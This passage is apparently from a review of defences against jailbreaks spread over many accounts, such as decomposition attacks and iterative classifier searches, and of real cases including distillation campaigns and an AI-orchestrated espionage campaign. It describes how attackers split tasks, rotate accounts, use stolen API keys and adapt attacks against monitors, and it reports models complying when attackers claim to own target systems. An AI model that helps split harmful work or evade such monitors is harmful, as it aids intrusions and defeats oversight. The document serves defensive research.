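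Their monitor follows Brown and colleagues' design but relies less on suspicion scores. As soon as a cluster contains five different queries, the monitor sends it to the second model, the cluster classifier. If the classifier finds the cluster harmful, the monitor refuses every later query that falls into it.

The researchers chose 35 harmful requests, most of which were among those in a public test set that were hardest for Boundary Point Jailbreaking to get past a classifier. They also tested PAIR, an older attack in which a language model proposes the revisions, and a simple baseline that tried many proposals without refining any. The table shows the share of the 35 requests that each attack got past the defence.

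| | Query classifier alone | With cross-account monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Proposals without refinement | 60% | 11% |
| Harmless queries blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

An iterative attack sends many similar queries, which fall into a few clusters. Once the monitor blocks those clusters, the attacker gets the same verdict whatever the query contains. This stops the search, because the attacker can't tell whether a revision was an improvement. The cluster classifier flagged Boundary Point Jailbreaking within a few queries on every request, although the attack was allowed 250,000. The test requests were chosen to be hard, which helped the defence because longer searches produce a larger number of similar queries. But the attack also failed every time on ten easier requests.

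PAIR's success rate depends on how much effort the attacker and defender put in. A better-tuned version succeeded on about 26% of requests, and on 49% with ten times as many queries. Sabolić and colleagues then rewrote the query classifier's instructions. With the new instructions, the tuned version succeeded on none of 15 requests, and the classifier blocked no more harmless queries than before.

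The researchers also built a second monitor, which groups queries by a written summary and a safety classifier's internal numbers as well as by the original text. It also reduced the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking to 0%. However, adaptive attacks restored success rates to as much as 100% against their own implementations of these defences.

Sabolić and colleagues did not test any deployed system, and they state several limits. Both monitors group queries by the similarity of their embeddings, so defences that link queries in other ways may not share the weakness. The classifiers were general-purpose models with written instructions, whereas leading developers train theirs for the task. Only one of the 35 requests concerned chemical or biological harm, where developers have put much of their effort. The researchers also expect both the attacks and the defences could be stronger.

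The success rates come from runs without harmless traffic. They show that the monitor can recognise an attack once it has grouped the attack's queries, but they give less evidence of how it would perform on a busy service, where harmless queries may fall into the same clusters.

### What harmless users lose

The increase in blocked harmless queries from 0.35% to 3.5% would be a serious problem in practice. A service with 10 million harmless queries a day would wrongly refuse 350,000 of them instead of 35,000. Sabolić and colleagues consider the 3.5% figure a lower bound, because they screened their 560,144 test prompts from public chat logs to keep only clearly harmless ones, and real traffic includes more borderline requests.

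A wrong verdict on a cluster does more damage than a wrong verdict on a query, because it affects everyone who later asks something similar. Large clusters also get more chances to go wrong. After the cluster classifier approves a cluster, it looks again each time the cluster has roughly doubled in size, at 5, 11, 23 and 47 different queries and so on. If the 81,196 conversations that shared a template in WildChat formed one cluster, it would go through 14 reviews. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each, independent of the others, the chance of at least one would be

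1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 13%,

and from then on the monitor would refuse everyone who used the template.

Adjusting the similarity threshold replaces one problem with another. A low threshold merges unrelated harmless queries into large clusters, which the cluster classifier is more likely to flag, while a high one splits an attack across many small clusters. Waiting for larger clusters before calling the cluster classifier made the monitor much cheaper to run but hardly changed the number of harmless queries it blocked. Refining the cluster classifier's instructions might help, but Sabolić and colleagues leave this to future work.

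A service could also have a person review a suspicious cluster instead of refusing requests automatically. Harmless users would keep getting answers during the review, but so would the attacker.

### Slower forms of aggregation

Anthropic has used cross-account grouping in this slower form since at least 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that analyses conversations after they take place. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic or the task the user wanted done. Clio then groups the summaries by embedding, gives each group a title, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can explore.

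For general research, Clio discards groups that come from only a few accounts, to protect privacy. Safety investigations skip this step, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts behind it.

Clio has found coordinated accounts that no review of single conversations would have caught. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be part of a coordinated operation, which the rules do forbid. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Several of these operations varied their format enough to defeat simple text matching, but Clio groups conversations by meaning. (A later section looks at what else companies have reported from real services.)

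Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, so covering 10 million a day would cost about $4,900 daily. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right category. That is accurate enough to guide investigators but not to ban people automatically, and Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

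Grouping can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. For each group, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it against a language model's rating of how concerning it was. The classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with job applications, and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Similar checks might reduce a real-time monitor's false positives.

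Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can't find an attack that leaves only one or two. A review after a day could still interrupt an iterative attack, which takes thousands of queries, but it would be too late if the attacker already had a finished jailbreak or the answers to a decomposed task.

Hierarchical summarisation, a related method, usually works on one user at a time. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues developed it when Anthropic gave its models the ability to operate a computer (*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, 2025). A language model condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). It then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on the overall pattern that rates the potential harm and cites specific interactions. Human reviewers use the rating to decide which reports to check.

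The method is good at finding harm that builds up over many interactions. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which generates fake ad clicks, and only the pattern of requests shows which. Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to assess harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues describe the method as a complement to Clio, which covers many users in less depth. If a click farm used forty accounts and sent one request from each, grouping by user would produce forty reports of one click each, and Anthropic would need Clio or something like it to connect them. In 2026, Anthropic still listed such offline monitoring among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, alongside real-time classifiers, access controls and safety training.

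## What can a defender do when accounts cannot be linked?

A service that can't tell which accounts belong together can still compare requests across all accounts and make extra accounts harder to get. Researchers have proved limits on both approaches, and these limits depend on the kind of attack.

### Telling many users from one

Douceur asked how a computer can check that two remote parties are distinct when no authority vouches for them. The only direct test is to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. In one version, the puzzle is to find an input whose hash ends in a set number of zeros, which takes many guesses but can be checked in one step.

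The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest device, so an attacker with 1,000 times that device's computing power can pass as 1,000 users. Everyone also has to solve the puzzle at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can register an unlimited number of accounts by solving puzzles one after another on the same machine. Any such puzzle at sign-up has this weakness because people join an online service at different times.

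Asking existing users to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a new user needs five existing users to vouch for them, an attacker who gets five fake identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

The remaining option is a trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by such an authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. A company that runs a chatbot is its own authority, so its defense depends largely on what it checks before opening an account.

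### TwinGate: linking requests by intent

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service knows nothing about who sends each request. Its detector targets decomposition attacks, whose pieces often have little in common on the surface. One piece might be a script that goes through a computer's folders, which is useful for backups as well as ransomware.

TwinGate computes two embeddings of each request. The first comes from an ordinary encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, and reflects what the text literally says. The second comes from an encoder trained to place requests close together if they serve the same harmful goal. For each piece i of a harmful task, training minimises

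−(1/|P|) × Σ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / T) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / T) ].

Here z is an embedding, P is the set of other pieces of the same task, and T is a constant. The outer sum runs over P and the inner one over all other requests in the training batch. The loss falls when the embeddings of one task's pieces move closer together and farther from those of other requests. Harmless requests appear only in the inner sum, so training pushes them away from harmful ones without pulling them towards one another. The training data also includes the complete harmful request, which gives its pieces a common point to cluster around.

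When a request arrives, TwinGate takes up to two steps:

1. If the request means almost the same as an earlier one, judging by the first embedding, it gets the same verdict.
2. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request if its second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

The first step protects people who ask common questions. Without it, the second encoder might treat many copies of a harmless question as pieces of one attack.

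On tasks absent from the training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. At a rate of 0.2%, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 20,000 of them. In a related test, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker already had one or two answers. Waiting for three matches instead of one reduced the share of tasks caught from 77% to 51%.

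Sun, Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. An automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Paraphrasing every piece raised this to 16%, and optimising the text against a copy of the encoder raised it to 18%. Further attempts hardly helped, because TwinGate also stores failed attempts, which makes later pieces of the same task easier to recognise.

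The paper supports these results with a geometric argument. Pieces that avoid detection must lie at least some angle r apart, which limits how many fit into the region that corresponds to one harmful goal. If that region has d dimensions and radius R, it holds at most (2R/r)^d pieces. This guarantee is weak because, with R equal to r and ten dimensions, it would allow 1,024 pieces, far more than an attacker needs. The case for TwinGate therefore depends on the experiments.

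The harmless requests in those experiments came from general collections of instructions and weren't chosen to ask for the same things as the attack pieces. Four months later, another paper led by Bowen Sun examined what happens when harmless users do ask for the same things.

### Three requests, two explanations

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three requests from three accounts. Each request is acceptable alone, but the three answers together complete a harmful task. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who never meet.

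The service receives the same text from the same accounts in the same order in both worlds, so any rule it applies leads to the same decisions. Allowing all three requests lets the attacker in the first world succeed, while blocking B stops that attacker but wrongly blocks an unrelated user in the second world.

More analysis of the requests can't separate the two worlds, because embeddings, suspicion scores and draft answers are all computed from data the service already has, which is identical in both. A payment card shared by the three accounts would help because it is new information about who is behind them.

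This doesn't make defence impossible, but it puts a price on it. Suppose that besides the attacker, nine harmless users ask for A, four for B and twenty for C, and the service can't tell the attacker's requests from theirs. The cheapest way to stop the attack is to block every request for B, which wrongs four people. If the service does this only half the time, it wrongs two people on average and stops half of the attacks. For an attacker with one attempt at each piece, the lowest possible success rate is

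max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the number of harmless requests that the service is willing to block, on average, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task.

The researchers' main dataset has 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests that match one of the pieces. D is 1,998, or 17.5% of those requests. If a service were willing to block at most 1% of them, it could block 114, and the attacker would still succeed about 94% of the time, even against an ideal defender.

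### When a defence works, and what retries change

The result above assumes that harmless users are as hard to recognise as the attacker. If harmless users return under known accounts, the service can trust those accounts and block the first request from any unfamiliar one. In the most favourable arrangement, the harmless requests for each piece all came from one established group. Blocking a single newcomer per task then stopped all 91 tasks, but also blocked 91 harmless requests, or 0.8%.

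Real traffic probably lies in between. When Sun, Zhao and colleagues assigned harmless requests to groups at random, the attacker's median success rate was 80% at the 1% limit.

Retries favour the attacker. Suppose that a defence blocks each attempt at a piece with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. An attacker who needs three pieces and has one attempt at each succeeds 12.5% of the time. With five attempts at each, the success rate is

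(1 − 0.5⁵)³ ≈ 91%.

A defender can avoid this by blocking every attempt at a piece, but then harmless users who try again also stay blocked. At the 1% limit, even the arrangement most favourable to the defender gives the attacker a success rate of 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Both figures assume that every blocked retry by a harmless user counts as another false block. If the service counted each such user only once, the paper's formula would give the same success rate for any number of attempts.

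The attacker also learns from each verdict. In simulations, an attacker who always presented requests in the same way had a median success rate of 47%. One who used a standard trial-and-error method to find which wordings and accounts got through reached 99%. The service can't learn in the same way, because it never finds out whether a request it blocked came from an attacker or an unrelated user.

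### Testing the limit

Sun, Zhao and colleagues started the dataset with 500 artificial cybersecurity programming tasks. They kept those that commercial models refused outright and that a weaker local model could complete only with help on the pieces. They also had models write harmless requests for the same pieces of code, and kept a request only if the resulting code passed the same tests.

The researchers compared ten policies, including no defence. They capped false blocks at 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No policy reliably stopped attacks while staying within both caps. The table shows results for task types the defences had not seen before, with the largest number of matched requests. The attacker used a new account for every request.

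| Defence | Attack success, 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinGate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian (judges single requests) | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, separate record per account | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 38% | 52% | 68% | 16.3% |

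Every policy that stayed within the caps let the attacker succeed at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always on the second. This headline result comes from 11 families of tasks outside the main set of 91.

TwinGate and the clustering monitor blocked nothing or almost nothing at every setting that respected the caps, partly because of the test conditions. The adapted TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens of requests that were typically over 1,000 tokens long, and in the harmless requests about half of those tokens were boilerplate. After the researchers fixed this, TwinGate could partly distinguish relevant requests from unrelated ones, but it was no better than chance at distinguishing attack requests from matched harmless ones. The clustering monitor used a very small language model as its judge, so the test is weak evidence of how the version from the previous section would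 perform.

A better judge would not remove the main problem, though. One policy had perfect information about which piece each request provided, but it stopped no attacks when it kept a separate record for each account. When it kept one record for all users, it stopped every attack but also blocked 25% of the matched requests.

Whether blocking these harmless requests is acceptable depends on how many people make them. In the test shown in the table, matched requests were 0.061% of harmless traffic, so the running-summary monitor blocked only about 0.015% of harmless traffic. Some services might accept that to stop a third of persistent attackers. In another test, matched requests made up 5% of harmless traffic, and the same monitor blocked 3.3% of harmless traffic. The researchers chose these shares because public data doesn't show how often harmless users ask for the pieces of harmful tasks.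 The harmless users blocked would mostly be people with a legitimate need, such as security staff.

### Does the limit apply to perturbation searches?

Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied only decomposition attacks. The two-worlds argument also holds for the spammer with forty accounts, in that the service can't prove that one party sent all forty messages. But the service can still block all close copies of a flagged message, whoever sends them, because every version advertises the same pills.

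The number of harmless users a defence blocks depends on how many of them send something similar to the attack. Few harmless users send slightly altered copies of a message that the filter has just blocked, so D is small. If D is zero, the defender can stop the attack without blocking anyone else. The proof therefore limits defences against a perturbation search far less than defences against a decomposition attack.

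Video frames and shared prompt templates are exceptions because they produce many harmless near-copies. A detector that blocks these near-copies based on resemblance alone faces the same trade-off as in the example with A, B and C.

Retries with feedback matter for both kinds of attack, since a query-based search consists almost entirely of them. But OARS, described earlier, exploited weaknesses in how detectors measure similarity, which better detectors might fix. No improvement in measuring similarity can supply the missing information about who combines the answers.

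### Verified identity

Identity checks supply some of that information by tying accounts to people. *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that in April 2025 OpenAI began checking identity documents for organisations that want to use its advanced models through its developer interface. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so an attacker who wanted forty verified organisations at once would need forty documents.

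Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. They need a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. The company does not accept scans, digital licences or student cards.

Linking requests to one person helps only if the service can then recognise an attack. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that could trace every request to its user and kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones. The researchers measured how often it ranked a random attacker above a random harmless user, where 50% is chance. With one language model as the judge, the figure rose from 71% for single requests to 86% for whole users. Attackers could still cause many false positives by mixing in harmless requests.

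An identity check makes extra accounts more expensive and leaves a record that investigators can follow, but it doesn't stop someone from using other people's documents or several people from working together.

Identity checks intrude heavily on users' privacy. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the data collected can include a template of the user's facial geometry. A company spokesperson said that the change applied to a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal. Anthropic's help page describes checks in a wider range of situations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to facial templates used to identify people, and companies may process them only under narrow conditions such as explicit consent.

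Users lose their anonymity as well, which matters most to people who ask about health, politics or abuse. Users without an accepted document lose access altogether. A service can limit both harms by checking only some users, but an attacker who doesn't look suspicious enough to trigger a check never has to pass one.

### A price for new accounts

A defender can require a fee or deposit for each account without asking for identity documents. How well this deters an attacker depends on how many accounts the attack needs. In the test shown in the table, an attacker with up to five attempts per piece used an average of 3.45 accounts against TwinGate and 5.42 against the running-summary monitor. At the average US price for phone verification given earlier, those accounts would cost $0.90 and $1.41, while the 295 accounts for an undetected Boundary Attack would cost about $77.

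To add $100 to the cost of the cheaper decomposition attack, a service would have to charge about $29 per account. Many honest users couldn't or wouldn't pay that, especially in poorer countries. Douceur identified the same problem with puzzles, which require computing power instead of money.

Repeated requirements are harder for an attacker to evade than a single test. Douceur noted that a system can keep checking whether each identity still stores the data assigned to it, so the attacker can't reuse the space for another identity. A monthly fee has a similar effect on an attacker who keeps a stock of old accounts, but not on one who abandons each account after one use.

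Even without a fee, opening and rotating accounts takes work and may create unusual patterns. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that services could also use payment details to establish who is behind an account, since banks already check their customers' identities. They did not test this, and it would exclude people without a bank account or card.

### Retry limits and less informative verdicts

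A strict retry limit, if enforceable, would remove much of the attacker's advantage. In a check that the dataset could register a successful defence, two simple detectors limited attack success to 0% and about 9% on the first attempt. After one retry, in which the attacker could change the wording and the account, both rates rose to about 99%.

An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening new accounts, so the service would have to limit attempts at the same piece across all accounts, which would also shut out harmless users. Retry limits are more useful against perturbation searches, which need dozens or thousands of queries. Any limit also hinders honest users, because they usually rephrase and try again when a request is wrongly blocked.

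A defender can also make verdicts less useful to the attacker. A social network can accept a post and remove it hours later, which slows the attacker's search. The difference between 47% and 99% in the simulations above suggests how much feedback can help an attacker. The clustering defence in the previous section also cut off feedback once it had blocked a cluster.

Delaying or hiding feedback is harder for chatbots, because a user who gets no answer knows that the request failed, whatever reason the service gives. Delaying every answer would make the service worse for everyone, and checking an answer before showing it delays text that would otherwise appear immediately. Vague refusals also leave honest users unsure what to change. Sun, Zhao and colleagues list delayed verification among the possible remedies but did not test it.

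### Restricted functions and shared signals

A service can also reserve some functions for approved users. In the main dataset, withholding one well-chosen piece of each task would stop all 91 tasks but affect 17.5% of the matched harmless requests. That share would fall if several tasks had pieces in common, to 13.4% when 80% of the pieces were shared. Users would have to apply for approval, but once approved they could still get answers.

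The burden would fall on people who can't easily prove a professional need, such as students and independent researchers. Approval doesn't guarantee good intentions, but it gives the service a reliable identity for grouping later requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues mention limits on tools and controlled release of answers as related measures, again without testing them.

If an attacker takes each piece of a task to a different provider, no single provider sees all the pieces. Providers could combine their records to bring the pieces together, but this would not show who combined the answers, so the problem of the two worlds would remain. Sharing fingerprints of known jailbreaks should work better, because a close copy of a known attack is suspicious whoever sends it.

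The experiments described above don't measure the benefit of sharing, but its risks are easier to foresee. If companies exchanged users' requests or identities, more organisations would hold sensitive data, and a mistaken flag at one company could cause someone to lose access to several.

### What the service has to remember

Detectors that work without account information avoid collecting identities, but they need a record of everyone's requests. TwinGate can hold about 6 million requests on one 40 GB graphics processor. A service with 10 million requests a day would fill that space in about 14 hours. More hardware would allow longer storage, but Sun, Li and colleagues argue that keeping such data indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

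To limit memory use, TwinGate merges similar old requests into one embedding and deletes those that have gone longest without a match. In a test that spaced the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible, it performed almost as well with room for 25% of the traffic as with unlimited memory, but performance dropped noticeably at 15%. Merging also reduces what the service stores about each person.

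The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for records of this kind, but it allows companies to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. A service would therefore have to justify keeping records for months instead of days. Preventing fraud can count as a legitimate reason to process data. Replacing names with codes, or text with embeddings, doesn't exempt the data from the GDPR if the company can still trace it to a person.

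Cross-account monitoring also makes mistakes harder to correct. A service may refuse a harmless user because of what a stranger asked the day before. It can't fully explain the refusal without revealing something about the stranger's request, and the user may not be able to fix the problem by rewording their own request.

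## What has been seen on real services?

Companies have caught people who spread millions of requests over thousands of accounts to copy a language model, and others who split a hacking operation into tasks that looked harmless. None of the best-documented cases shows an attacker using many accounts to change an input step by step until a classifier passes it. The closest parallel is an espionage group that kept rebuilding its malware until security products stopped detecting it.

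### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest cases involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The technique is standard, but US developers' terms of use forbid rivals from distilling their models. Individual requests are often ordinary questions, so the evidence is mostly in their number and pattern.

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026), a study of how providers can detect misuse, Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 exchanges per account.

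Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains how the company traced each campaign to a developer. The company compared IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Most of this evidence is about who sent the requests, and detectors that compare only content don't use it. Such evidence could show whether the three requests in the previous section's example came from one attacker or several strangers.

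These campaigns used extra accounts in both ways described in the first section. According to the online law and policy journal Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones to hide the pattern. Park and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated queries defeated their detector unless a filter first picked out the related ones.

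OpenAI's case involved far fewer requests per account. The attackers wanted the model's reasoning, the record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest observed activity to the first week of July 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts fitting the same pattern from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

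Over those two days, each user sent four prompts on average. Chen and colleagues' per-account detector would have missed them, because it can't flag an account before its 51st query. Testing random batches of traffic would have worked little better. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 16,000 prompts would make up 0.08% of two days' traffic. The batch test described earlier missed about 40% of attacks even when attack queries made up 5% of traffic.

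OpenAI found these users through a pattern their prompts shared, so comparing requests across accounts can work on a real service, at least when an attack relies on one unusual trick. OpenAI declined to give Johnson further details for security reasons, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many honest users might fit the same pattern.

OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw the attackers had used, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. It blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot AI for a "core cluster" of the activity but published no technical evidence for this. It also said it was unclear whether all of the activity, which involved 15,000 users, was related.

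This many accounts need not be expensive. Buying a new phone verification for each of the 15,000 users would have cost $3,900 at the average US price given earlier.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, treats investigating coordinated campaigns as a separate layer of defence from protecting individual requests. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI now closes whole networks of linked accounts, up to tens of thousands of accounts in a week. This catches accounts that did too little to look suspicious on their own, but honest users can also lose their accounts if OpenAI wrongly links them to a network.

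### Attackers who use other people's accounts

An attacker can also take over existing accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The attacker switched between keys, so the requests were mixed in with those of the rightful owners.

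A stolen account has a real history, so a defence that blocks new accounts but allows established ones would let it through. The honest owner may also lose access when the provider responds to the attack.

Anthropic also reports that a criminal group used software to get past identity checks and produce verified accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces. This part of the group's work did not target Claude, but similar methods could threaten identity checks on AI services.

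### Operations split into harmless-looking tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers divided their intrusions into tasks that looked like routine technical work and gave Claude each task without the wider context. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It did not say how many accounts there were.

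This was a decomposition attack, but the attackers did little to keep their traffic from standing out. Lee notes that Claude did 80–90% of the work and made thousands of requests, often several per second. An attacker who wanted to stay below per-account limits would have spread those requests out.

People sometimes split up work for reasons other than avoiding detection. The September 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. One AI agent divided the work among many others that ran at the same time. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring. Ordinary programmers also have agents divide large jobs this way, so a monitor can't treat the division itself as evidence of an attack.

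Provider reports cover only operations that the provider noticed. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), a study by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, instead analyzes prompt logs from computers on which attackers had run AI coding tools. The attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

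Talos found that attackers could get past safeguards by splitting risky work across several sessions and files. The clearest example was Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents. No agent had the full objective, and Talos found little or no evidence that the models resisted. The study doesn't describe any splitting across accounts, but logs from an attacker's computer mainly record the attacker's requests and may not show which account sent each one.

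Most of the attackers used simpler methods. They often told the model that they owned the system they were attacking, or that the work was part of a hacking competition, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar evasion techniques. When one model refused, its user switched to one without safeguards. Attackers who succeed this easily have little reason to pay for thousands of trial queries and the accounts to send them from.

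### Has anyone seen a gradual search?

The espionage group with the malware, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products detected its tools. If a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware, and they were designed to repeat this until it went undetected. The spammer in the running example does much the same with a message, using only the filter's verdicts.

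The comparison is imperfect, though. Anthropic refers to signatures and "static detections", which look for known features, so the group may not have been trying to evade a trained classifier. The changes also had to keep the malware working, but they didn't have to be small. Anthropic doesn't mention extra accounts, and the group may not have needed any. If it tested the malware on its own copies of the security products, their makers would have received no stream of near-identical queries to detect.

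A new detection rule used to force attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools, but AI agents can now do most of that work unattended. Anthropic concludes that this automation shifts the burden back to defenders.

Cisco Talos documents a spam operator with a database of tens of millions of contacts. The operator's software rotated five subject lines and recorded how many messages with each one arrived and how many recipients opened them. The operator mainly wanted to find out which addresses still worked. A spammer could also use such records to learn which wording gets past a filter, but Talos describes no gradual rewording of blocked messages. Gmail limited the operator's mail, but said this was because the messages had failed a check of the sender's identity.

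In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) compared academic research on adversarial examples with industry practice. They concluded that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. One of their three case studies examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial image-based detector. The pages used tricks such as blurred, cropped or stretched company logos, which anyone can make with ordinary image software.

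These pages are evasion attacks on an image classifier, and some of the changes are slight. But a finished page doesn't show how the phisher arrived at it. A phisher who blurred a logo once and happened to succeed would produce the same page as one who tried two hundred degrees of blur from two hundred accounts. Telling them apart would require the detector's query log, which wouldn't include tests run elsewhere.

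Apruzzese and colleagues also wrote before attackers had AI agents to run long searches for them. Judging by the Talos logs, simple tricks may still be enough, but the work of searching deters attackers less than it did in 2022.

The attacks described earlier on a nudity detector, image-labelling services and the classifiers of Claude and GPT-5 showed that gradual searches work on commercial systems. Researchers ran those searches and had reason to publish them, but a criminal with a working method would want to keep it secret.

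### Why the public record is incomplete

Companies choose which cases to publish, so case studies can show that a tactic exists but not how common it is. Anthropic states that its September cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Another Anthropic analysis, of cyber misuse, draws on 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, while it banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2026.

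They also leave out attacks that succeeded unnoticed. Split attacks are more likely than most to be missing, because each account leaves so little evidence. A provider that never compared the spammer's blocked messages with each other would count them as ordinary spam. The Talos logs include some activity that providers may have missed, but only from attackers careless enough to expose their logs.

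A provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly seem to use several companies' models for one purpose. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, say that Chinese developers spread their requests across providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. Some requests go through intermediaries that hide information about the user. The agencies recommend that companies compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

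Commercial and political interests probably influence what becomes public too. A company would rather announce that a foreign rival distilled its model than that a spammer evaded its classifier. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has called on Congress to legislate and tighten export controls. The advisory supports the companies' general account, but the US government has its own interest in that dispute. These interests don't make the cases false, but they could help explain why so much of the evidence on coordinated accounts concerns distillation.

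### A simulated service

Researchers could measure much of this with real traffic in which the attacks are labelled. Lee knows of no public dataset of this kind, and says providers don't release one because it would reveal how many attacks got through, create legal risks, and teach attackers which behaviour detectors look for. Attacks may also be so rare that examples are hard to collect. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, it takes about 10 million requests to get 1,000 malicious ones.

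Lee therefore simulated the traffic of an invented AI company. A user's behaviour in each simulated session depends on earlier sessions and on any campaign the account belongs to. For example, accounts in the same campaign might become active at the same time. Lee then trained a detector to classify each session as harmless or as one of eight kinds of misuse, such as distillation, jailbreaking or the use of stolen credentials.

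The detector separated harmful sessions from harmless ones almost perfectly when judged against the simulator's record of which sessions were attacks. The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.993 out of 1. This curve shows what share of the reported sessions are real attacks as the detector catches more of the attacks.

A real safety team would have less reliable labels, because it learns about some attacks late and labels some accounts wrongly. The same detector scored only 0.313 when judged against such labels, because each attack it found that the team had missed was counted as a false alarm. A company that tests a new detector against its own records could therefore reject one that is more accurate than those records.

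Identifying the type of attack was difficult even with correct labels. For each type, the F1 score combines precision, the share of reports that are correct, with recall, the share of cases found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The macro-F1 score is the plain average of the F1 scores for all nine classes, so a rare type of attack counts as much as harmless use. Because about 98% of the sessions were harmless, a detector that labeled every session harmless would be right about 98% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.11.

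Lee's detector had a macro-F1 of only 0.295 when it chose the most probable class for each session, because that class was usually "harmless". For example, it would label a session harmless if it gave a 60% chance of harmless and a 35% chance of distillation, even though 35% is far above the usual figure for distillation. A decision rule with thresholds can report such a session as distillation, and using one raised macro-F1 to 0.489 with no loss of accuracy.

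That is still a weak result for a simulation in which the detector trained on the same kinds of attack it later had to recognise. Real attackers can change their behaviour, and the 0.993 depends on the simulator's assumptions. The task was also easier than the one a provider faces with a split attack. The dataset contains coordinated campaigns that combine several types of misuse, but Lee did not test whether the detector could identify them, because a detector that classifies one session at a time cannot recognise them.
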